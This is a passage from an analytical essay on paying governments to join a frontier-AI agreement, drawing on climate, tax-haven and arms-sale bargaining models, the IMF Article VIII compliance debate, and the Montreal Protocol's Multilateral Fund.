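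The closest AI parallel is a government that was already planning to regulate large training runs. If it expects to be offered chips for regulating, it has a reason to postpone its law, because it would be in a weak position to ask for payment afterwards. In the six-jurisdiction example, A would have complied without payment, but with enough warning of the offer, it could make itself look like B or C.

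### Building something in order to be bought out

A government can go further and make itself more troublesome before negotiations begin. Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, model two regions that first choose their climate policies separately and later negotiate over emissions and payments. They find three reasons for a region to choose a lax early policy, such as building coal plants, that makes it more expensive to cut emissions later.

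One reason is brinkmanship. If the talks fail, a region with many coal plants will pollute more and hurt the other region, so the other region will accept a worse deal to avoid failure. This matters most for a region with a lot of bargaining power.

A region with little bargaining power has a different reason. It expects a deal to leave it only slightly better off than if the talks failed, so it prepares for them to fail. Without a deal it would pollute more, so it has less use for clean equipment.

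The third reason applies if each extra ton of pollution does more damage than the last. A region committed to high emissions then makes each additional ton more harmful for everyone, which pushes the other region to cut its own emissions.

Because of these effects, emissions after a delayed agreement are always higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. They can even be higher than if the regions had never negotiated, though not in every case. In Beccherle and Tirole's example of investment in green equipment, the regions invest as much early on as they would with no prospect of talks, and the later agreement still reduces emissions.

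The AI equivalent of a coal plant might be a national frontier programme. Suppose starting one would cost a government $4 billion, finishing it would cost another $1 billion, and the finished programme would be worth $3 billion. The government wouldn't normally begin, since it would lose $2 billion. But once it had spent the first $4 billion, it would gain by spending the last $1 billion, so a threat to finish would be credible.

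Suppose also that the finished programme would do $20 billion of harm to a foreign payer, by adding to the risk of an accident or starting a race. Cancelling it would then leave the two sides $18 billion better off together. If they split this equally, the government receives the $2 billion it would have gained by finishing plus half of the $18 billion, or $11 billion in total. After subtracting the cost of starting, it has made $7 billion.

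The government would not have started the programme without the prospect of being paid to cancel it. Once the programme is under way, however, $11 billion looks to the payer like a good price for avoiding $20 billion of harm. The payment even has high additionality if measured from the day of the deal, because the government would otherwise have finished the programme.

Few governments could credibly threaten to develop frontier AI, and one that tried might face export controls instead of an offer of payment. A government could more easily announce a large data-centre park with loose rules, or delay a planned inspection law. A payer would struggle to distinguish these threats from ordinary industrial policy, because governments have many other reasons to want an AI industry.

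One of Beccherle and Tirole's effects may be reversed for AI. A region whose neighbour pollutes heavily has more reason to cut its own emissions, but a government whose rival is building dangerous systems might build its own faster.

### Buying out havens one at a time

The order of the deals can matter as much as the amounts paid. Suppose four AI havens share activity worth $12 billion a year to them, and a payer wants all four to adopt strict rules. If one does, its activity moves to the havens that haven't.

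The payer could offer to pay only if all four havens agree. If one refuses, the other three will stay open, so it would continue to earn $3 billion a year. Each haven therefore needs $3 billion a year to agree, and the total cost is $12 billion a year.

If the payer instead approaches the four havens separately, each may be sure that the other three will sell regardless of what it does. A haven that refused would then be the only one left and would earn the full $12 billion. Each therefore demands $12 billion, for a total of $48 billion, although the activity is still worth only $12 billion.

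The result depends on what the havens expect. If each thinks its refusal would end the buy-outs, the first needs $3 billion, the second $4 billion, the third $6 billion and the last $12 billion. The total of $25 billion is still more than twice the price of the joint offer. A payer that ran out of money after three deals would have achieved nothing, because all the activity would have moved to the fourth haven.

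*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) models two tax havens that compete for foreign capital by keeping their fees low. If one closes, the other can attract more capital and charge more for hiding it, so it becomes more reluctant to close. Closing only one may even leave the high-tax countries worse off.

Governments had mostly made agreements with tax havens one at a time. According to Elsayyad and Konrad, OECD countries and financial centres signed only about 100 agreements to exchange tax information between 2000 and the London summit of 2009. Elsayyad and Konrad find that a payer who has to approach havens one by one will find it cheaper to start with the larger ones, but recent agreements had mainly involved smaller ones. Using a different model, Pieretti, Pulina and Zanaj (2019) also found that high-tax countries lose the least when havens comply simultaneously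 and as early as possible.

A joint offer on AI would be a type of minimum participation clause, a rule that an agreement takes effect only when enough jurisdictions have joined. It would give every haven a veto, including one that didn't want money or was hoping for more.

Havens for AI may also be less interchangeable than tax havens. Money can move in a day, whereas a new data centre needs power, chips and construction, so the last haven couldn't immediately absorb everyone else's training runs. This gives a payer more time to finish a series of separate deals. The payer has less time if developers can rent existing computing capacity in the last haven.

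### Threatening to supply a rival

So far, the changing outside option has helped the holdouts, but a supplier can also use it against them. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies a seller whose customers care who else gets the product. A country that doesn't buy a weapon is worse off if its enemy buys it, so the country's outside option depends on what the seller would do if it refused.

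For example, suppose two rival governments would each gain $2 billion from a stock of advanced chips and lose $10 billion if the other got them. The seller can tell each government that the chips will go to its rival if it refuses to pay. Each would then pay up to $12 billion, which is $2 billion for having the chips and $10 billion for keeping them from its rival.

The seller can do even better by not selling the chips. Each government would pay up to $10 billion to keep the other from getting them, so the seller could collect $20 billion and keep the chips. Jehiel and colleagues show that not selling is best for the seller when the harm to non-buyers is much larger than the buyers' profits.

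An AI coalition that controlled the chip supply could use the same threat to recruit members. This would lower *v* in the participation constraint instead of raising *p*. A government that would refuse $2 billion worth of chips might accept them, along with inspections, if they would otherwise go to a hostile neighbour.

This would be a dangerous way to promote a safety agreement. If a government defied the threat, the coalition would have to send chips to a country that might not have accepted any rules, or lose credibility with everyone else. The threatened governments might also work together. In the 1994 working paper, Jehiel and colleagues found that the seller's best scheme is proof against collusion if the buyers can't make side payments to each other, but allied governments often can.

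### An outsider may gain a lead

The models borrowed from climate policy omit an important incentive to stay out of an AI agreement. A country that stays out of a climate agreement mainly saves the cost of reducing its emissions, but one that stays out of an agreement to limit frontier AI may also overtake the members and gain better weapons, stronger companies or more influence over other countries.

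The simple model can include this. With just four countries, three of them in a coalition, each member gets 5.5 and the outsider gets 9.5. If the outsider joined, all four would get 8, so it needs a payment of 1.5 to join, as before. If staying out also gave it a lead worth 7, at the expense of the three members, it would need 8.5.

The members can still afford this. They would gain 14.5 in total if the holdout joined, because joining would also end its lead. A lead therefore raises both the payment the holdout requires and the amount the members are willing to pay.

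Keeping the four together is now much harder, because any member that leaves can expect to gain a lead. The coalition was already 6 short of what it needed to keep everyone in, and the lead raises that shortfall to 34. An agreement could still hold if members could detect a departure quickly and catch up, since the lead would then be brief and worth less.

This problem is much more serious for jurisdictions with a lot of compute. A country with hardly any gains no lead by refusing to sign, so the climate models may describe it fairly well. The United States and China could gain a lead, and each would worry far more about the other's absence than about the absence of a hundred smaller countries.

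A lead may also be worth less than it seems. If the most advanced systems are likely to escape human control, the country that builds them first will suffer too. A government that believes this has less reason to hold out or ask for a large payment than one that thinks it is giving up a safe and decisive advantage.

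## Do treaties that pay attract more members, and does membership change what they do?

In theory, payments can hold a coalition together or discourage countries from joining, depending on the assumptions. Environmental treaties provide some evidence, because some have funds that pay members and others don't. The two questions about these treaties are whether a fund attracts more members and whether joining changes how members behave.

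### Do funds attract members?

The broadest evidence comes from *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Koubi, Mohrenberg and Bernauer, 2020), which covers 154 countries and 178 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2011. Its dataset records whether each country ratified each treaty in each year. Once a country ratifies a treaty, that country-treaty pair drops out of the data unless the country later withdraws. A logit model then estimates how much each feature of a treaty or country multiplies the odds of ratification in a given year.

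Their paper is mainly about treaties that let non-governmental organisations attend meetings, but the same three researchers also used the data to study funds. They found that countries were more likely to join treaties that had a fund. Countries were also more likely to join if contributions were voluntary, and if the fund paid only certain members.

This fits the participation constraint. A fund makes membership more attractive to recipients but more expensive for contributors. Voluntary contributions remove most of that expense but make it less certain that the fund will have any money. The researchers recorded only whether a treaty had a fund, so a nearly empty one counts the same as a large one.

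Whether a treaty promises members any assistance is a related measure that gives some idea of the size of the effect. In the appendix to *Ratification of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, the odds of ratification in a given year are about 1.7 times as high if a treaty promises assistance to all members, and 2.5 times as high if it promises assistance only to developing countries.

Ratifications make up only about 1% of the observations. If a country had a 1% chance of ratifying each year, multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise its chance of ratifying within ten years from about 10% to 22%. But the effect on probabilities is much less certain than it looks from these figures. In a simulation based on a smaller group of treaties, assistance for developing countries raised the chance of ratification by 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 46.

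### Which came first, the fund or the popularity?

These figures don't show that assistance caused the ratifications. Negotiators may be more willing to create a fund when rich countries care about the problem and expect to join anyway, so treaties with funds may have been more popular to begin with. If negotiators instead offer money mainly when poor countries are refusing to join, treaties with funds start at a disadvantage, and the comparison understates what the money achieved.

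Koubi and colleagues control for some of this. The odds ratios above account for whether a country helped negotiate the treaty, which multiplies its odds of ratifying by more than five. They also account for the share of countries that have already ratified, which should capture some of a treaty's general popularity. But this second control may remove part of the real effect of assistance. If assistance attracts early members and they attract others, the estimated effect of assistance leaves out those later ratifications because they are attributed to popularity.

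Treaties with assistance for developing countries are also somewhat more likely to provide for monitoring, enforcement and dispute settlement. They make up only about 6% of the observations, so a few unusually popular treaties could strongly influence the result.

A better test would follow a treaty that added a fund after it opened for ratification, and compare the countries that became eligible for money with those that didn't. If ratifications rose only among eligible countries, the treaty's general popularity would not easily explain the rise.

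A treaty's rules may affect who joins as much as its payments do. Spilker and Koubi, who studied 162 countries and 220 treaties, found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, which have strong obligations and provisions for monitoring, enforcement and settling disputes. This finding is also uncertain, since monitoring and enforcement were associated with slightly more ratification in the 178-treaty model. If demanding rules do deter countries, negotiators can attract more members by asking for less, and those members will find it easier to comply.

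### Why high compliance can mean little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) wrote *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* in response to scholars they call the managerial school. These scholars had found that states mostly comply with treaties, even without the threat of punishment. They attributed the occasional failures to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity and unexpected social or economic changes, and recommended assistance instead of punishment.

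Downs and colleagues compare this finding to a school orchestra that still makes few mistakes after its rehearsals have been cut. The orchestra may have switched to easier music, and governments similarly tend to choose treaties they expect to keep. A treaty that requires no change in behavior should have an almost perfect compliance record, so to judge a treaty we need to know its depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

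Their model shows why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two countries with 100% tariffs would both gain by reducing them, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. If the treaty reduces tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating. Larger reductions make cheating more tempting and require longer punishments. Under the model's assumptions, even the threat of a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

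Several of their historical examples fit this pattern. The SALT II arms treaty would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, and most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before ratification of the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly; one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. In world trade and European integration, governments strengthened enforcement as they agreed to deeper cooperation.

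Downs and colleagues acknowledge exceptions, such as the START treaty, which cut the strategic missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% without provisions for enforcement. But the Soviet Union was collapsing, so it is hard to know how many weapons it would have kept without the treaty. Most of their examples have the same problem, because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise.

The historical evidence is therefore suggestive at best, but the logic of the orchestra comparison is hard to dispute. Payments could help support a deeper agreement if they stop when a member cheats, but they could also buy signatures on a shallow one.

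### Did signing Article VIII make a difference?

The best-known attempt to measure this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. A government that accepts it promises not to restrict current payments to foreigners. For example, the government should let a company get the foreign currency it needs to pay for imports. Accepting is voluntary and permanent.

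Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that governments sign IMF commitments to convince investors that they will keep their economies open. Breaking the promise would damage their reputation, so signing should make them less likely to impose restrictions later. The IMF gives no direct reward for signing, so this is a case of membership without a side payment.

The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Non-signatories restricted payments in 76% of yearly observations and signatories in 26%, a difference of 50 percentage points. After controlling for economic conditions and each country's history of restrictions, Simmons found that signing reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 points.

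Some of the remaining difference could come from selection. Suppose 50 governments are keen on AI safety and 50 are reluctant, and that 80% of the keen governments and 20% of the reluctant ones inspect data centres whether or not they join an agreement. If 40 keen governments and 10 reluctant ones join, 68% of members and 32% of outsiders will inspect data centres. Membership appears to raise the inspection rate by 36 percentage points, although it has no effect.

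A payment can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose it goes only to countries with weak regulators, so that 40 reluctant governments and 10 keen ones join. Even if joining raised every member's chance of carrying out inspections by 20 points, only 52% of members would carry them out, compared with 68% of outsiders, so a successful payment would look harmful.

### The case for screening

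von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argues that Article VIII mostly identified governments that were already willing to comply. In the four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. After controlling for economic conditions, von Stein could not distinguish their behaviour in these years from that of countries that had already signed. Future signatories also restricted payments less than countries that never signed, even long before signing.

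The way the IMF recruited signatories supports this interpretation. It encouraged governments to remove restrictions, and usually urged them to sign only after they had.

Simmons had controlled for measurable factors, but a government's commitment to open markets is hard to observe. von Stein therefore used a selection model, which estimates the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. If a government signs when its measured circumstances make this unlikely, some unmeasured factor probably encouraged it. If such governments also restrict payments less than expected, a researcher can use the model to infer that the same unmeasured factor influences both decisions, and try to separate its effect from that of signing.

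With this method, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country removed them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concludes that selection explains between 31% and 95% of the effect estimated with a standard model.

A selection model has to assume how the hidden factors are distributed, in this case as a joint bell curve. It is much more reliable if some measured factor affects whether a country signs but doesn't otherwise affect its restrictions. Such factors are hard to find, because most things that make a government want to sign a treaty also affect its willingness to follow the rules.

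### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government might sign only if it expects to comply, and later keep its promise in a crisis because it has signed. They also argue that the treaty may have caused some of the changes before signing, if governments were preparing to meet its requirements.

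This objection is fair, but von Stein had considered its second part and found it less convincing. Governments trying to build a reputation would have little reason to become less compliant soon after signing, yet signatories were more likely to have restrictions in later years than in the year they signed.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a serious problem in the selection model. One of its variables equals one only in the years after a country has signed, so a value of one perfectly predicts that the country is a signatory. The statistical method therefore has no well-defined best estimate, however much data there is.

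They then tested how much of the disagreement came from selection. When they assumed no hidden factors but kept the rest of von Stein's model, the estimated effect rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points for countries that had just restricted payments, and from 12.9 to 16.4 points a year later. Most of the difference from Simmons's original result came from other choices, especially how the models accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. This weakens von Stein's claim about selection, but also shows that the original estimate of 27 points was sensitive to modeling choices.

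Simmons and Hopkins used matching instead of modelling hidden factors. Matching compares each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They looked at six-year periods around 66 signings and found good matches for 42 to 47, depending on how they filled in missing data. The signatories and their matches had restricted payments equally often during the four years before the signing, and were similar in trade, income, openness to foreign capital and other characteristics.

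Signatories were 17.7 percentage points less likely to have restrictions in the year they signed (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) and 24.2 points less likely the following year (3.9 to 43.1).

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in restrictions (points) | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | 50 | Signatories were no different to begin with |
| Simmons | Up to 27 | The controls capture all important differences |
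| von Stein | 13 at first, then almost none | Hidden factors follow the assumed distribution |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 18 in the year of signing, 24 a year later | Matched countries have no important hidden differences |

Matching doesn't settle the dispute. According to von Stein, the IMF generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions. So a government that decided to open its economy might remove its restrictions and sign in the same year, while its match, which hadn't decided to open up, did neither. The two would look identical beforehand, so researchers using matching would attribute the whole difference to the treaty. Looking at only one further year doesn't help much, because the new policy would probably last at least that long.

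The two methods also estimate the effect of signing for different governments. Von Stein estimated what signing would do to an average non-signatory. In one of the matched samples, the signatories had barely changed their behaviour before signing, with the share restricting payments falling from 70.5% to 65.9%. Many signatories that lifted their restrictions well before signing probably had no good match. Signing may have had more effect on the matched countries because they still had more to change.

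Signing probably made some difference, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Selection clearly explains a good deal of the raw 50-point difference.

### Could researchers test an AI agreement?

Article VIII was easier to study because the IMF reported restrictions in both signatory and non-signatory countries. An AI agreement with inspections would produce detailed information about its members and much less about outsiders. Researchers would need the same measures for both, such as whether developers test large models before release and whether cloud companies check their customers.

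These records should begin several years before anyone announces an offer. If a government delayed a law it already planned to pass, hoping to be paid for it, the payment would seem to have caused the law. Other governments may change their rules early to qualify, and a comparison that began when they signed would miss this change.

Researchers would also need to know which governments received offers, what the offers were worth and which ones refused. They could use draft laws, regulators' budgets and offers from rival suppliers to help match governments with similar intentions, although some plans might still be secret.

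Eligibility rules could provide stronger evidence. Suppose a fund gave chips only to countries with an average income below $15,000. Countries just above and just below the limit should be fairly similar, so a sharp difference in their later AI rules would probably be due to the offer. If there were too few chips for every applicant in the first year, the fund could choose the first recipients by lottery and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison would show how the chips affected governments that applied, but not whether the offer had attracted the right ones.

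Researchers could separate the effect of the chips from that of membership only if some members joined without chips or received them later. Otherwise, a country might build more data centres because of the chips and inspect more of them because of the rules, and it would be hard to tell from the number of inspections how much either contributed.

Researchers would still have few cases to study. Simmons and Hopkins started with 66 signings, and their main result had an interval 39 points wide. An AI agreement might have only twenty members, and no other country is a good match for the United States or China. For those two, researchers would have to look for evidence that the offer changed a particular decision, such as a training run that a government had approved before the negotiations and cancelled afterwards.

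## Did the Montreal Protocol's fund bring in the countries that mattered?

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. China and India stayed out at first. In June 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply, and within two years both countries had joined. Every member of the United Nations now belongs to the treaty.

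The order of events suggests that the fund brought in the countries that mattered. But the treaty also restricted trade with non-members, substitutes for CFCs were improving, and many poor countries had joined before the fund existed.

### Why China and India mattered

Neither country used much of these chemicals in the 1980s. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's population but used 88% of its CFCs, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010). When the treaty took effect in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption, according to Gilligan (2004). Based on use at the time, there seemed to be little reason to pay most of the remaining countries to join.

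China, India, Indonesia and Brazil mattered because of their future CFC use. By 1989 China had twelve factories making CFCs and India had four, and demand for refrigerators was growing fast. Pfluger cites projections that growth in the four countries would double the 1986 baseline for CFC production, even if they all followed the original rules.

Those rules were loose for developing countries, which could use up to 0.3 kilograms per person each year. China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used up to 330,000 tonnes a year. The whole world had produced about 900,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s.

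China and India therefore resembled the possible AI havens discussed earlier. But unlike a haven that expects little AI investment, they had a lot to lose by joining, because they expected their refrigeration and chemical industries to grow.

### The deal in London

The 1987 treaty promised developing countries help but did not say how much money they would get. *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, by Zhao and Ortolano, draws on interviews with Chinese officials to describe how ministries then viewed joining. The State Planning Commission was opposed because it thought China lacked the money and technology to replace the ozone-depleting chemicals. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would force new factories to close. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted China to join so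 that those manufacturers could export to member countries.

Chinese ministries agreed that the country would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid. In 1989 China proposed an international fund, and it lobbied with India for one.

Negotiators planned for the two countries from the start. A 1990 working paper from UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, estimated that existing members would need about $120 million over three years, and that a longer list of countries, including India, China and Brazil, would need another $100–120 million. The final agreement, in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), set up a fund of $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with up to $80 million more when more countries joined.

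The text doesn't name China or India, but UNEP's director told the meeting that two of the missing countries had over a third of the world's people and that such countries needed incentives. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined.

Both delegations said at the end of the meeting that they would recommend joining. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, did so after days of sometimes heated talks about access to the new technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

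China acceded on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991). A week later the members raised the fund's budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India acceded on 19 June 1992, and by December the budget had reached the full $240 million, a British minister told parliament (Hansard, 1992).

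The Multilateral Fund avoided one of the problems with paying holdouts. In Hoel and Schneider's model, countries that join early bear their own costs and help pay those that wait. The fund instead paid every developing country that qualified, including those that had already joined, so Mexico and Nigeria lost little by joining early.

The countries paying into the fund also worried that it would encourage demands elsewhere. One major contributor insisted in London that the fund should set no precedent for other negotiations, and the members put a similar clause into their decision. The clause had little effect. DeSombre (2000) notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many later environmental efforts adopted the same approach.

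### How the offer works

Under Article 5 of the treaty, a developing country can receive money if its consumption of controlled substances stays below 0.3 kilograms per person. A sharp limit creates awkward cases, and one developing country complained in London that its consumption put it between the two sets of rules.

Qualifying countries also got a ten-year grace period. Under the rules as tightened in 1990, rich countries had to stop using CFCs by 2000, and qualifying countries by 2010. The delay reduces the net cost of joining, because a government can wait for substitutes to become cheaper, but it also lets the problem grow. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, identifies the grace period as a source of instability.

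The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. The list that members adopted in London includes converting factories, buying patents, retraining workers and retiring equipment early. Since payments are based on these costs and not on bargaining power, countries should receive little beyond what they spend to comply. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries failed to exploit a fairly strong position in the talks over money.

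A government could still exaggerate its costs, as in Kerr's model. But an engineer can check the price of refitting a refrigerator factory much more easily than anyone could check what a country lost by cancelling a training run.

A country that wants money first has to draw up a national programme. International agencies then help to prepare and run the projects. Under the original arrangements, UNEP handled information and research, the UN Development Programme helped with feasibility studies, and the World Bank managed investments. The fund's Executive Committee had to approve any project or group of projects costing more than $500,000. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the committee rejected all the agencies' work programmes as confusing and overlapping.

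Donors and recipients each have seven seats on the fund's Executive Committee. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of each group. *Financing environmental policies in the South* describes this as almost revolutionary in relations between rich and poor countries. The arrangement gave recipients some protection against donors changing the terms later, but it couldn't make donors pay. By June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53 million that members had pledged for the year.

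The last part of the offer is a penalty. Article 4 bans trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them, and it also covers products made with them. This lowers *v*, the value of staying out.

The penalty and the payment reinforce each other. Suppose complying would cost a country a net $100 million, and the trade ban would cost it $70 million if it stayed out. It will join if it is paid $30 million. Without the ban, it would need the full $100 million. If its exports then grow until the ban would cost it $110 million, it will join without being paid.

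### Do the payers still pay?

Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the fund since 1991. They now also pay for cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced some of the older chemicals but warm the climate. The members added HFCs to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment of 2016.

Members renegotiate the budget every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest amount so far, the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported. For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat announced.

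The total is 41–57% of the estimated need, but the Secretariat calls it adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that a lack of new money isn't the only thing holding projects back.

Recipients worried about this from early on. Zhao and Ortolano report that the fund was nearly $10 million short for eligible projects in December 1994, and that some experts thought donors had slowed their payments once developing countries had joined. In the mid-1990s, the Indian magazine Down To Earth complained in *The phase continues* that India had received just over $10 million towards a phase-out that it expected to cost the fund $2 billion.

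Chinese officials pushed to phase out the chemicals well before the deadlines, partly because they feared that donors would stop paying. Doubts about the donors sped up compliance in this case, but they could just as easily discourage a government from joining.

### Would they have joined without the money?

If the fund was the main reason for joining, countries with a lot to give up should have stayed out until it existed, as China and India did. But the London agreement's list of contributions includes 23 developing countries that owed nothing because they qualified for help under Article 5. All of them, including Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, had joined before the fund was in place.

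Some of these countries may have been counting on the help that the 1987 treaty promised. Another 13 developing countries joined in the year after the London meeting, which suggests that a definite sum made a difference. But members had begun to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members in 1990, so the ban could also explain the timing.

The trade ban gave countries with trade at stake a reason to join even without payment. China was one such country, since its refrigerator makers wanted to export and it still imported 40% of its CFCs in 1991. Such a ban also gets stronger as more countries join, because fewer trading partners remain outside. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) studies treaty timing with a model in which spillovers like this make each country's entry encourage others to follow, the reverse of the free-riding in the coalition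 models.

Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, also argues that the trade restrictions were central to the treaty's success and that payments helped bring in developing countries. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, distinguishes two possible effects of trade restrictions, stopping production from moving to countries outside a treaty and making it costly to stay out.

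Some later evidence suggests that trade matters. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that countries ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster when they liberalized trade. This is only an association, and most of the countries had already joined the treaty.

The trade ban had been in the treaty since 1987, but China and India were still outside almost three years later. That is evidence that the ban wasn't enough at the time, but weaker evidence that they would never have joined without aid, because a government that expects to be paid will refuse to join whether or not it needs the money. China's ministries had agreed to hold out for aid, but they might have changed their minds if the rich countries had refused and Chinese exports had kept growing.

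India had fewer exports at stake and more reasons to refuse. About two-thirds of its users of the chemicals were small or informal businesses, and the government didn't know how to find them all. Many Indians also objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. Pfluger concludes that India joined because joining the treaty was the best way to get aid and avoid the trade penalties, and that payments were the dominant factor for both countries.

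The fund would have mattered much less if replacing CFCs had cost almost nothing, because nearly every country would have joined without being paid. But DeSombre argues that substitutes weren't ready in 1987. DuPont, the largest American producer, had stopped looking for them around 1980 and started again only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many of the new chemicals sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs.

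Substitutes for CFCs became competitive partly because of the treaty. It guaranteed a market for them, and the US tax on CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 in 1995. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023) found that the protocol increased research and innovation on substitutes. Their low cost can help explain why countries found it easy to stay in the treaty, and perhaps why the last ones joined, but it doesn't explain what China and India did in 1990.

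Rich countries' own gains explain their side of the bargain. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-run benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. It put the benefits at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States made the cuts alone. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that perceived costs and benefits also explain why the United States accepted this treaty and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

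The United States was the kind of payer that Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge's model requires, because it valued the result much more than the others did. The American share of the fund's first budget was at most $60 million. Some American companies also gained. Rabe (2026) points out that firms with patents on the new chemicals benefited from the treaty's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies, and DeSombre adds that much of the fund's money bought equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries.

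| Explanation | Who would have joined without the fund? | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | Rich countries, and poor ones with little to give up | Why Chinese exporters wanted to join anyway |
| The trade ban | Countries with trade at stake, probably including China in time | Why China and India were still outside in 1990 |
| Cheap substitutes | Almost everyone | Why the early substitutes cost so much more |
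| Rich countries' gains | Rich countries | Why 23 developing countries joined before the fund |

A later episode in China helps separate some of these explanations. In 1992 the members added controls on methyl bromide, a pesticide. China could get only limited help with replacing it unless it ratified the amendment, but it still hadn't ratified when Zhao and Ortolano published their study in 2003. The environment agency wanted to ratify, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly objected because they had no substitute they trusted. Here the prospect of money didn't outweigh a high and uncertain cost.

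The fund most likely brought China and India into the protocol sooner, and it could probably do so cheaply because staying out was already becoming expensive. The case that the fund was necessary is stronger for India than for China. For most small countries, it probably changed what they could afford to do more than whether they joined.

### Did members keep their promises?

Joining didn't lead to quick cuts. China's use of the chemicals kept growing during the grace period while rich countries stopped theirs, and by 1997 the country accounted for 30% of world consumption and 34% of production. It missed the voluntary targets it had set for 1996 but met the first binding limit, a freeze on CFCs in 1999.

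The fund did more to help than pay for equipment. Countries had to report their data to get money. China's environment agency also gained staff, training and authority by managing the projects, so it had its own reasons to defend the treaty against other ministries.

How the fund paid also mattered. At first it paid for separate projects, so one factory could convert while another expanded. From 1998 it paid China to cut halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, across the whole industry, in yearly instalments that depended on national cuts. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* finds that this approach closed major loopholes and worked far better. In van Benthem and Kerr's forest model, signing up whole countries helps for a similar reason. In 2013 the fund agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its entire production of HCFCs, a later group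 of ozone-damaging chemicals, by 2030 (ACHR News, *Agreement Will Eliminate China's Production of HCFCs*, 2013).

Private companies were harder to control than governments. In the 1990s, smugglers brought CFCs from countries where production was still legal into countries that taxed or banned them. DeSombre cites industry estimates that up to 20% of the CFCs then in use may have come from the black market.

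The most serious known violation came after 2010, the deadline for all countries to stop producing CFC-11, which manufacturers used in insulating foam. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that global emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the rise to eastern China by combining measurements from South Korea and Japan with models of how the wind had carried the gas.

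Eastern China is estimated to have emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The most likely cause was new production, which the treaty prohibited.

China's government responded with inspections and prosecutions. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had also fallen sharply.

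Membership and payment did not stop Chinese companies from breaking the rules for several years, but they did give China a clear obligation to act once others had found the emissions. The episode is evidence of imperfect compliance and fairly effective correction, although the correction depended on two monitoring stations downwind.

Many regions still have no such stations, and scientists never located the source of part of the increase. In November 2026 the members discussed building more, especially in the Global South, but couldn't agree on how to run them. They also discussed a continuing gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas.

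### How AI differs from ozone

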